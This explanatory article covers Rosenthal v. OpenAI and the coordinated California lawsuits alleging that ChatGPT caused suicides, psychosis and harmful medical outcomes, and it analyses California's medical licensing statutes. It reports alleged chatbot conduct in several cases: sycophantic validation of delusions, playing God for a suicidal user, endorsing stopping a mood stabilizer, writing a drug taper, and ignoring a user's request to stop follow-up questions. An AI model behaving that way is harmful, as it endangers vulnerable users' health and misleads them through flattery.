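# Rosenthal v. OpenAI and the 2025–2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health

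## How the lawsuits began and how such a case proceeds

In October 2026 David Rosenthal sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), Rosenthal alleges that the program broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment. His suit is part of a series that began in August 2025. Parents, spouses, former users and, since June 2026, state governments have sued over conversations with ChatGPT that they say ended in suicide, psychosis, overdose or dangerously delayed treatment. Most of the private suits are in California courts and rest on long-standing rules about dangerous products and careless conduct.

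Nearly everything the public knows about those conversations comes from complaints. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit and states what the person suing, the plaintiff, alleges. The plaintiff's lawyers write it and choose which messages to quote, and no court has tested its claims when it is filed.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

ChatGPT answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 and by August 2025 reported more than 700 million weekly users. Lawyers for the early plaintiffs cite that figure in the petition that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of a conversation. OpenAI has changed the model many times while keeping the product's name. Most of the conversations at issue were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released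 in May 2024 and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. All eight of the earliest suits concern that model, and the lawyers date the harm in each to April 2025 or later.

Developers refine such models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement above correction. A model can therefore learn to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety, a tendency known as sycophancy. This matters little to someone who wants a recipe, but someone who has begun to believe that he has overturned physics, or that his family is against him, may find the belief confirmed whenever he returns to the chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in at least one version when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in late April 2025 as too flattering. Edelson's *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades* puts the reversal a week after the rollout and less than three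 weeks after the death of Adam Raine, whose parents brought the first suit. The update came too late to have affected him, so it is evidence of a tendency in the model but not direct evidence about his case.

Stored memory can strengthen the effect. A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps details from earlier chats and supplies them to the model along with the new message, so the chatbot may refer in May to a divorce the user mentioned in March. This is convenient, but it can also make the program feel like a friend who remembers. The early plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed features including memory, humanlike mannerisms and round-the-clock availability to foster dependency. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that OpenAI's systems stored the words of Lines,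 who survived a suicide attempt, and built "a psychiatric profile" of him. OpenAI's internal records would be needed to establish whether any such profile existed, beyond a store of remembered details.

### The filings, August 2025 to October 2026

In October 2024, a mother filed the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. She sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over her son's suicide. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. OpenAI offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. The same day, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

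Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four of the seven concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Joshua Enneking and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, all adults, allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Irwin's lawyers state that he spent a total of 63 days in psychiatric facilities (Tech Justice Law, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Ortutay, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, 2025). OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking."

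Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years before it changed. Ceccanti's widow, Kate Fox, gives a similar account in Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, saying that her husband was an early user who had no trouble until GPT-4o. A fault in the new model could explain this pattern, but so could a change in the user's life at about the same time, which a complaint alone cannot rule out.

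By the end of January 2026, four more cases were pending in California. In one, Stephanie Gray sued over the death of her son Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. She alleges that he had come to treat ChatGPT as a confidante and therapist (CBS News, *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). In another, the college student Darian DeCruise alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he was a prophet (OECD, *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis*, 2026). In early February, a San Francisco judge agreed to group these and the earlier suits as the coordinated cases, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

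Another suit followed on March 5, when a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman sued both OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Redmond's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (2026). In April, a woman sued over her former boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT. She alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and helped him produce documents he used to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

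In May 2026, some plaintiffs began to sue over medical advice. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued on May 12 over an overdose that they attribute to ChatGPT's guidance, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported. The Florida pastor Scott Winters sued in July. He alleges that the chatbot's recommendations delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026). In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a plan for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They say ChatGPT designed the plan, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. All three suits include the licensing claim, which is that ChatGPT did what California law reserves for licensed professionals. Rosenthal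 applies this claim to mental health, the subject of most of the earlier filings.

Rosenthal filed his suit in a month when many others also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints from October 13 and 14 alone, not including Rosenthal's. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims; Florida had brought a similar suit in June. One was a proposed class action in federal court over the collection of children's data. The other four were private suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, and two were brought by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis.

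Counts of the lawsuits vary with the date and with which suits are included. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13 cases for the group that the judge formed in February, while the San Francisco Superior Court's order lists 12. The difference is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the plaintiffs had listed but the judge left out because he had no sign of proper notice. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The most recent figure is 33 coordinated cases, reported on December 1 in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) by The San Francisco Focal, a small local news site.

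Larger totals may include a separate set of federal suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In those suits, victims and witnesses accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the police to the alleged shooter. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) counted 30 such complaints on September 2, after seven in April.

### The lawyers and the defendants

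Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought the seven suits of November 2025, as well as the 2024 suit against Character.AI. Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, is an advocacy group led by Meetali Jain that litigates over harm from technology. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, brought cases against social media companies before it took on chatbot cases. Jay Edelson's firm, Edelson PC, represents the Raines. It prepared their original complaint with Tech Justice Law and now represents them without it. Edelson (2026) also describes suits against AI companies over stalking and mass shootings.

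Other firms have joined particular cases, including the Lanier Law Firm for the Shamblins and McKool Smith for Hill and Works. Press releases from the plaintiffs' lawyers warrant the same caution as the complaints. For example, when Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib, Hill and Works suits, it wrote that the cases "demonstrate" OpenAI's deliberate decision to release a defective product, which the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

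The defendants vary less. The suits filed in November 2025 name OpenAI, Inc., two related companies (OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings) and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Later suits also name OpenAI Group PBC, the current for-profit company, or the OpenAI Foundation, which is the new name of the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. The Raines also sued unnamed employees and investors as "John Does," placeholders that a plaintiff can replace with real names after learning them from the evidence.

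### From complaint to trial

These are civil cases, so nobody faces prison, even where a plaintiff borrows a term such as "manslaughter" from criminal law. The plaintiffs want money and, in many suits, court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. A California civil case can pass through five stages, though most settle or otherwise end before the fifth.

The plaintiff begins by filing a complaint in a superior court, California's trial court. When the user has died, relatives usually bring both a wrongful death claim for their own loss and a survival claim, which belonged to the user and passes to the heirs or the estate. The clerk who accepts the complaint does not judge whether the claims are sound.

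The defendant may then file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim because the facts alleged, even if true, would not make the defendant liable. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only the law, so OpenAI cannot use this stage to show that a conversation went differently, and the ruling does not establish what happened. If the judge sustains the demurrer, the claim fails as written, though plaintiffs often get a chance to amend it. If the judge overrules it, the defendant must answer the claim.

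In the Character.AI case, for example, a federal judge in Florida ruled on a motion to dismiss, the federal equivalent of a demurrer. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and so not subject to product liability law. As National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains, the judge treated the chatbot as a product for those claims because the mother's allegations concerned specific design features. Her case could therefore proceed, but she still had to prove that the design was defective and that it caused her son's death. The ruling does not bind California judges, although they may find its reasoning persuasive.

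The next stage is discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence. Each side can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. For the first eight suits, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of records. The full chat logs matter at this stage because they show what a complaint left out. Plaintiffs can also look for the internal warnings they allege. Judges' rulings during discovery concern what a party must hand over, so an order to produce a safety report is not a finding that the product was unsafe.

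Once they have that evidence, either side can ask for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. The judge then considers whether the evidence leaves a real dispute about any fact that could affect the outcome. For example, OpenAI might argue that no evidence connects its chatbot to a user's breakdown. If the plaintiff can't offer any, OpenAI wins that claim. If two qualified experts disagree about the connection, the judge must normally leave the question to a jury, without deciding which expert is right.

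At trial the jury decides the disputed facts. The plaintiff has to show that the essential facts are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. At least nine of the twelve jurors must agree on a verdict. The judge decides some matters alone, including claims under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a California statute that allows court orders and restitution for unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The losing side can appeal.

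Coordination puts the early stages of many cases before one judge, but every plaintiff keeps a separate suit. A verdict for one family would not prove the next family's claim, though lawyers on both sides would use it to estimate the settlement value of the other cases. A superior court's ruling on a point of law does not bind other courts, because only a published appellate decision can do that. When the first plaintiffs asked for coordination in November 2025, their lawyers noted that appellate judges had written very little about harm from chatbots.

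## What Rosenthal alleges and which cases his resembles

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old San Francisco resident, began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry. He spent weeks in hospital later that year, which he blames on the chatbot's advice about his medication. *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), an article on the Turkish news site Samanyolu Haber, summarizes the complaint he filed in San Francisco.

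### Rosenthal's account

Rosenthal already had a history of attention deficit problems and depression. He alleges that he used ChatGPT more and more intensively, became dependent on it and came to treat it as a medical adviser. He says he asked it which medicines to choose, what doses to take and what to do about the treatment his doctor had prescribed.

Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT gave him incorrect information about how medicines interact and supported his decision to stop taking a mood stabilizer his doctor had prescribed. Mood stabilizers limit swings between mania and depression, and psychiatrists generally advise patients not to stop one without supervision, because the illness can return. He says that his mental health deteriorated and that he needed weeks of hospital treatment.

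Rosenthal argues that ChatGPT's advice broke California law because the chatbot has no medical license or professional competence. His lawyers also say OpenAI designed it more to increase engagement than to keep users safe, which they consider a particular risk to mental health. Many of the earlier plaintiffs make the same claim about its design.

Samanyolu Haber quotes none of the messages, so readers cannot tell how Rosenthal put his questions or whether ChatGPT also urged him to speak to his doctor. The article does not explain why the doctor prescribed the mood stabilizer or what the hospital diagnosed. It mentions Rosenthal's lawyers without naming them and includes no response from OpenAI. TRT Haber, from Turkey's public broadcaster, describes a matching case under the same headline, *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti*. The two reports probably share a source, so they should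 not count as independent confirmation.

Rosenthal's formal claims and the relief he wants are also unknown, and they matter because the licensing argument can lead to different remedies. He can seek damages for his illness and time in hospital if he uses the licensing law to show that OpenAI was negligent, but not under the UCL.

It is also unclear whether the suit has joined the coordinated cases. A judge has to add each suit to that group, even if it was filed in San Francisco.

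It is also unclear which model Rosenthal used. OpenAI made the newer GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, about two months after he started. If his most important conversations came later, he may not be able to use the other plaintiffs' evidence about how OpenAI built and tested GPT-4o.

### Five survivors who report psychosis

Jacob Irwin, whose case is one of the better documented, was 30, on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, according to TweakTown's *ChatGPT admits it drove an autistic person to mania*. He had been discussing his theory of faster-than-light travel with ChatGPT. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law Project's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) that he developed an "AI-related delusional disorder" as a result. He spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities between May and August 2025 and lost his job and his house, Good Morning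 America reported. At one point he signed himself out against medical advice, and his family later had to restrain him from jumping out of a moving vehicle.

Irwin's complaint also cites his medical records, which describe fixed beliefs, grandiose hallucinations and paranoid thinking. The records are stronger evidence of his condition than anything his lawyers wrote, because medical staff made them while caring for him, but they do not establish what caused the condition.

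Press coverage has also emphasized a supposed confession. TweakTown reported that ChatGPT had acknowledged failing to provide reality checks and emotional safeguards. This is weak evidence, far less useful to a court than the messages that preceded it. A language model has no reliable access to the process that produced its earlier replies, and it is likely to apologize when asked what it did wrong.

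Rita Chesterton, a Pennsylvania woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2026. Her lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general. She first used ChatGPT in 2023 to learn about autism, according to New Jersey Globe's *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*. She alleges that she repeatedly asked the chatbot to stop ending its answers with follow-up questions or suggestions, but that it kept starting again.

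Her crisis came in July 2025, during a family vacation in Mexico. According to Redmond, Chesterton alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced her delusional beliefs and that she had a psychotic break, during which she threatened to harm herself and her relatives. She then completed a partial hospitalization program, in which patients receive psychiatric treatment by day and go home at night. She tried to go back to work, but had a setback in January 2026 and was still on medical leave when she sued. In her suit, she asks for more safeguards in ChatGPT.

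The allegation about follow-up questions is unusually easy to check, because the chat logs should show whether Chesterton made the request and what happened afterward. If she is right, she will have a specific example of a feature that prolonged a conversation against the user's stated wishes. That is easier to prove than a general charge that OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold people's attention.

Darian DeCruise is the college student from Georgia. His complaint, quoted in *Lawsuit* (Farivar, 2026), alleges that ChatGPT "convinced him that he was an oracle" and told him he was "meant for greatness." He spent a week in hospital, where he was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. According to the OECD summary of the case, he alleges that the chatbot's design fostered emotional dependence and that it failed to recommend medical help. The diagnosis confirms that he was seriously ill, but it also gives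 OpenAI an alternative explanation for his illness, since bipolar disorder often first appears around college age.

The table compares Rosenthal with Irwin, Chesterton and DeCruise, and with Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in the same month he did. Every entry about ChatGPT's conduct or its effects is an allegation, and "unclear" means the point is not established.

| Plaintiff | Earlier diagnosis | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Injury | Main claims |
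|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Attention deficit and depression | Gave wrong information about drug interactions; supported his decision to stop a prescribed mood stabilizer | Worsening mental health; weeks in hospital | Unlicensed medical advice; design that favored engagement over safety. Full list unclear |
| Irwin | On the autism spectrum; no mental illness | Confirmed his belief in a theory of faster-than-light travel | Delusional disorder; 63 days in psychiatric facilities; loss of job and house | Design defect; failure to warn |
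| Chesterton | Unclear | Reinforced delusional beliefs; kept adding follow-up questions after she asked it to stop | Psychotic break; partial hospitalization; medical leave | Profit placed ahead of known mental health risks. Full list unclear |
| DeCruise | Unclear | Convinced him he was an oracle; did not recommend medical help | Psychosis; a week in hospital; bipolar diagnosis | Design that fostered emotional dependence. Full list unclear |
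| Hill | Unclear | Carried on months of harmful conversation | Psychosis | Release of a defective product. Full list unclear |
| Works | Unclear | Carried on months of harmful conversation | Psychosis | Release of a defective product. Full list unclear |

Rosenthal's injury resembles those of the other five, since all six report a mental health crisis and at least four needed hospital care or a hospital program. His account of how it happened differs because he is the only one whose known allegations center on medication.

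### Wrong advice and reinforced delusions

The private suits over ChatGPT and health describe two main ways a conversation can do harm. In an advice case, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer about diagnosis or treatment and that someone was harmed by following it. In a delusion case, the plaintiff alleges that the conversation itself caused or worsened the user's illness by confirming false beliefs.

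The suit by the Florida pastor Scott Winters is a clear example of an advice case. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o sent him several hundred messages of personalized and inaccurate medical advice. Winters was having recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. One message told him he was "nowhere near" the point that leads to being permanently bedbound, and praised his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery." He blames such advice for the delay in treating his blood clot. His complaint does not depend on his having lost touch with reality, because a rational person could have followed the same advice and been harmed in the same way.

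Rosenthal's suit most closely resembles the one that the parents of Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy, filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 27, 2026. Wan and Rosenthal both stopped taking a medicine that controlled a serious condition, and the plaintiffs in both suits say ChatGPT helped them do so.

ChatGPT allegedly played a larger role in Wan's case than in Rosenthal's. Law360 reported that Wan's parents say ChatGPT designed her tapering schedule. Rosenthal reportedly says only that it supported a decision he had made. A written schedule is also easier for a medical expert to assess than a few words of encouragement. No court has tested the allegation that the taper contributed to Wan's death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

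The two kinds of case require different evidence. In an advice case, the plaintiff can often point to one answer or a few. A doctor or pharmacist can testify about what the correct answer would have been, and pharmacy records may show whether the user acted on the wrong one. The remaining medical question is whether acting on it led to the injury.

A delusion case seldom depends on a single message. Praising an amateur physics theory once would not harm most users. Irwin claims that ChatGPT kept praising his theory as he became ill, so his lawyers need long stretches of the conversation to show this. They also need evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested the model, because no profession has a standard for how to discuss faster-than-light travel. They have to compare ChatGPT with a safer version that OpenAI could have built, such as one that challenged his theory or ended the conversation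 when he showed signs of mania.

The remedies also differ. OpenAI could address many advice cases with a fairly narrow change, such as having ChatGPT refuse to write tapering schedules and refer the user to the prescribing doctor. That would not have helped Chesterton, whose complaint is about false beliefs and unwanted follow-up questions. To prevent a case like hers, OpenAI would have to change how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary conversation, including conversations where health never comes up.

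A user's earlier diagnosis does not determine which kind of case it is. Irwin had no history of mental illness and Jacquez, another plaintiff, did, but both of theirs are delusion cases. Futurism's *Reality Break* reports that Jacquez came to believe he was talking to a conscious spiritual entity and stayed up all night talking to it. His family involved the police, and he returned to hospital for roughly four weeks of combined inpatient and intensive outpatient care. He kept using ChatGPT even though relatives and medical professionals tried to intervene. His earlier condition may make it harder to prove what caused the relapse, but the replies he complains of are still not medical advice.

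The legal claims are not a reliable guide either, because lawyers usually plead every theory that might succeed. Wan's parents, for example, bring product liability claims alongside the licensing claim. A better test is whether a particular allegation would still make sense if the user had held no delusions. Winters's allegations would, but Irwin's depend on his delusion, because without it they describe only a chatbot agreeing with him about physics.

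### When a suit involves both

This test works less well for Michael Lines's complaint. During a weeks-long manic episode, Lines told GPT-4o that he was Jesus Christ and that he wanted to "come home" to God. Tech Justice Law alleges that the chatbot took on the role of God and promised to meet him. Lines then attempted suicide and survived. His suit also includes a negligence claim based on California's Business and Professions Code, which contains the licensing rules for doctors and psychologists.

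The central facts make this a delusion case. The messages that open the complaint contain no diagnosis or treatment recommendation that a doctor could judge right or wrong. But Lines was also asking for help, and the chatbot replied with what looked like emotional support. If his negligence claim rests on the licensing rules, his lawyers will probably have to argue that such support amounts to psychological treatment. That is harder to argue than what Wan's parents need to show, because a plan for withdrawing from a prescription drug is much closer to what a doctor does.

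Rosenthal's suit is a similar mixture, mostly about advice. His allegation about drug interactions easily passes the test, because the information was either correct or incorrect and could have harmed a user in any state of mind.

His allegation about the mood stabilizer is harder to classify. If ChatGPT first suggested that he stop taking it, or told him that stopping was safe, it gave him treatment advice. If he had already decided to stop and the chatbot merely agreed, the problem looks more like the sycophancy that Irwin describes. The Turkish report describes support for his decision, which suggests agreement, but a translated paraphrase is not enough to draw a conclusion from.

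It also matters when he became ill. People who are becoming manic often feel unusually well and see no need for their medication. If this happened to Rosenthal, his decision to stop may have been an early symptom, and ChatGPT's support may have made an existing relapse worse. If he was stable when he asked, his case is simpler, since it would be that bad advice led him to give up a drug that was working. The full chat logs and his medical records could help establish whether he relapsed before or after he asked.

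A single message can both strengthen a delusion and advise someone to stop treatment. Suppose a man who believes God has cured him asks a chatbot whether he still needs his tablets. A reply telling him to trust what he feels would do both, and his lawyers could reasonably plead it under either theory.

It therefore makes more sense to sort the allegations than the lawsuits. If a judge ruled that a chatbot cannot break the licensing laws, Rosenthal would lose what appears to be his main argument but could still pursue any claim he has made about ChatGPT's design. Wan's parents would keep their product liability claims. Irwin's design and warning claims would be unaffected because they do not depend on ChatGPT having acted as a doctor.

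## Whether a chatbot can practice medicine without a license

The licensing claim is based on two California statutes that legislators wrote with human practitioners in mind. Section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code makes it an offense to practice medicine, or advertise that one does, without a license. It applies to anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" a "physical or mental condition of any person." The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, jail or both. Section 2903 forbids the unlicensed practice of psychology, including psychotherapy.

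Section 2052 is the better fit for Rosenthal's allegation about a mood stabilizer because it covers mental as well as physical conditions, and California psychologists do not ordinarily prescribe drugs.

Section 2903 is harder to apply to a chatbot because it defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship" to help someone change harmful feelings or behavior. Tech Justice Law's complaint for the Florida pastor, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, paraphrases this definition but omits the words about a professional relationship. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT used "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to alter his feelings, but sympathetic people who aren't therapists do much the same in ordinary conversation. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called an earlier version of this claim "unconventional."

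Neither statute gives an injured patient a right to sue. Prosecutors and licensing boards enforce them, so a private plaintiff has to rely on them as part of another claim.

### Two routes into a civil suit

One route is negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself serve as evidence of carelessness. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury has to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, which is difficult when the industry is only a few years old. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets the plaintiff rely on a statute instead. The court presumes that the defendant was careless if four things are true:

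1. The defendant violated a statute. Winters alleges that OpenAI practiced medicine through ChatGPT without a license.
2. The violation caused a death or injury. He blames ChatGPT's advice for the blood clots that nearly killed him.
3. The injury resulted from the kind of event that the statute exists to prevent. His lawyers describe this as harm from medical services by someone without the training to provide them safely.
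4. The injured person belongs to the group that the statute protects. They define the group as members of the public who seek or receive medical care.

A jury normally decides whether the defendant broke the statute and whether the violation caused the injury. The judge decides what kind of harm the statute addresses and whom it protects, so OpenAI can contest both points in a demurrer, before any evidence comes in. Even if a plaintiff establishes all four elements, OpenAI can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done.

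The other route is the UCL, which forbids "unlawful" business practices and so lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law, even one that doesn't itself allow private suits. The plaintiff must have lost money or property. Winters's lawyers say he gave OpenAI valuable personal data. They also mention in a footnote that he bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in June 2025, which is a more conventional loss. Restitution might return the subscription fee but would not cover his hospital bills.

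The UCL is therefore useful to Winters mainly as a way to get a court order. He wants OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis and treatment, in a way users cannot get around. He also wants the company to destroy GPT-4o and suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe.

Neither route has much precedent. *AI in Health Care* (2026), an analysis of the suit by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that the case may be the first to test negligence per se against the maker of a generative chatbot.

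### The argument, premise by premise

A plaintiff must first show that ChatGPT diagnosed or prescribed. Winters alleges that in June 2025 GPT-4o compared his sitting and standing blood pressure, ruled out some conditions and told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate. He says it then drew up a recovery plan and recommended one antidepressant over others.

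OpenAI can answer that the chatbot only offered information about what Winters's symptoms might mean, and that Winters himself concluded he had dysautonomia. One of his hospital records supports this reading, since a doctor described the dysautonomia as "self-diagnosed from the internet."

California's definition of diagnosis favors Winters, however. Section 2038 covers any attempt to establish whether a person has a disorder, "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever, and whether gratuitous or not." It also mentions machines used to make a diagnosis and present the person with a conclusion. This language helps a plaintiff suing over a free chatbot, but Winters's lawyers do not cite it in their licensing claim. The word "prescribes" would be harder for them, because it usually means writing an order that a pharmacist can fill. ChatGPT cannot do that, though a judge might decide that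 recommending a particular drug and dose is enough.

The next premise is that the statute covers a company's software. The part of the code that contains section 2052 defines "person" to include corporations, so being a company does not exempt OpenAI. But nobody at OpenAI examined Winters or wrote the messages he received. OpenAI could argue that legislators wanted to stop human impostors and that judges should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly.

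OpenAI could also argue that the US Food and Drug Administration already regulates medical software. The agency decides which diagnostic programs need review before sale, and one of its advisory committees is considering generative AI tools for mental health, according to ArentFox Schiff.

The plaintiffs can reply that a company always acts through people or tools. A clinic could not avoid the licensing law by replacing an unlicensed employee with a machine that gave patients the same diagnoses. This argument is strong for a machine built to diagnose, but ChatGPT has many other uses, such as writing poems and fixing spreadsheets. The plaintiffs will probably need to show that OpenAI knew people used ChatGPT for medical advice and encouraged them to, which makes the company's marketing relevant.

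It is easier to show that the statute protects people like the plaintiff. Licensing laws exist so that patients do not have to rely on the medical judgment of someone who lacks the training, and Winters received the advice himself. The same point is harder to make in a suit over legal advice that Nippon Life, an insurer, brought against OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. The insurer sued for interfering with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law, as National Law Review reports. A woman in a dispute with the company over disability benefits had used ChatGPT to prepare 21 motions, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon Life was her opponent, and rules about who may practice law chiefly protect clients.

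OpenAI may object that a chatbot, unlike an untrained person, has medical knowledge. In a randomized study by the Oxford Internet Institute, summarized by ArentFox Schiff, chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers supplied all the clinical details. But people who consulted the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. They left out symptoms, and the chatbots didn't ask about them. This failure to ask supports the plaintiffs, because questioning patients properly is part of a doctor's training. The study used models of GPT-4o's generation, so its results apply better to these lawsuits than to current products.

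The user's location may be a greater obstacle. In *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), a California appeals court let prosecutors charge a Colorado doctor who had prescribed over the internet for a patient in California. The decision suggests that a practitioner needs a license wherever the patient is. If so, Florida's licensing law might fit Winters's claim better, and Washington's might better fit the claim over Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy, who lived in Seattle. Their lawyers can respond that OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT in San Francisco. Winters's complaint also refers to a "fatal injury within this State," although he survived and his account does not place him in California. The phrase probably came from another complaint. Rosenthal lives in San Francisco, so his location should not be an obstacle.

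The plaintiff must also prove that the violation caused the injury, and the lack of a license does not make advice wrong. New York's highest court used this reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient became paralyzed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. The court held that she had to prove he had treated her carelessly and could not use the missing license as proof. New York later changed the rule by statute, and the decision never bound California courts, but OpenAI can still make the same argument.

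Winters's best reply is that section 2052 prohibits the diagnosis itself. If OpenAI had complied, ChatGPT would have declined to diagnose him, and he might have gone to the hospital when people at his church urged him to. He would still need medical experts to show that going earlier would have helped.

According to his records, his doctors attributed the large clots to immobility but also thought smaller ones might have caused his earlier dizzy spells. If so, the clotting may have begun before ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in his recliner. That would make it harder to blame the chatbot for the clots, but easier to argue that its reassurance delayed his treatment by weeks.

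### Four test cases

Publishing a medical encyclopedia is clearly not practicing medicine. An entry on epilepsy may describe the symptoms and usual drugs in great detail, but the publisher does not try to find out whether a particular reader has epilepsy. Some of Winters's early conversations were similar. He asked how two of his conditions were connected and whether they often occurred together in men in their mid-fifties. If answering such questions counted as practicing medicine, publishers and search engines would be breaking the law too.

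Advice from a friend is a harder case for the plaintiffs. If a man shows a friend his rash, and the friend says it is shingles and tells him which cream to use, a literal reading of section 2038 would make the friend a criminal, because even an unpaid opinion can be a diagnosis. The law exempts emergencies and "the domestic administration of family remedies," but not every casual opinion fits one of those categories. No sensible prosecutor would charge the friend, and a judge would look for a way to exclude such advice from the statute.

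The most plausible test for practicing medicine is whether someone regularly offers medical judgments to the public. OpenAI might say that ChatGPT is like a friend who gives medical advice, because conversations with it are informal and the user starts them. But a friend advises a few people. According to Winters's complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for medical advice each week.

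A diagnosis from uploaded lab results is harder to classify. In February 2025, Winters asked whether his results on a prostate blood test were typical of a particular kind of inflammation. ChatGPT allegedly replied that such levels were "not typically expected" and explained why. He could have found much the same information in an encyclopedia with a table of normal ranges. ChatGPT then asked whether the results were his own and offered to help develop a treatment plan for his symptoms. That offer looks more like practicing medicine, because the plan would depend on his test results and his history.

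A judge could try to separate explaining what a number means from naming the patient's disease, but users can easily infer the disease from the explanation. Someone who learns that a certain level indicates diabetes, and knows that his own level is higher, has effectively received a diagnosis. The distinction would be clearer where the chatbot combines several results, rules out alternatives and tells the user what is wrong, as Winters says it did with his blood pressure readings.

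The plaintiffs' case is strongest when a chatbot writes a personal schedule for stopping a prescription drug. Writing one requires choosing doses for a particular patient, deciding how quickly to reduce them and responding to any symptoms. The schedule also replaces the prescribing doctor's instructions.

California's sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 let people without a medical license, such as herbalists, offer some kinds of care if they tell clients they are unlicensed. The exemption does not cover anyone who recommends stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed. An herbalist who did what Wan's parents say ChatGPT did could not rely on it, even after telling the client they were unlicensed. The same rule would help Rosenthal if he can show that ChatGPT recommended stopping his mood stabilizer and didn't just agree with him.

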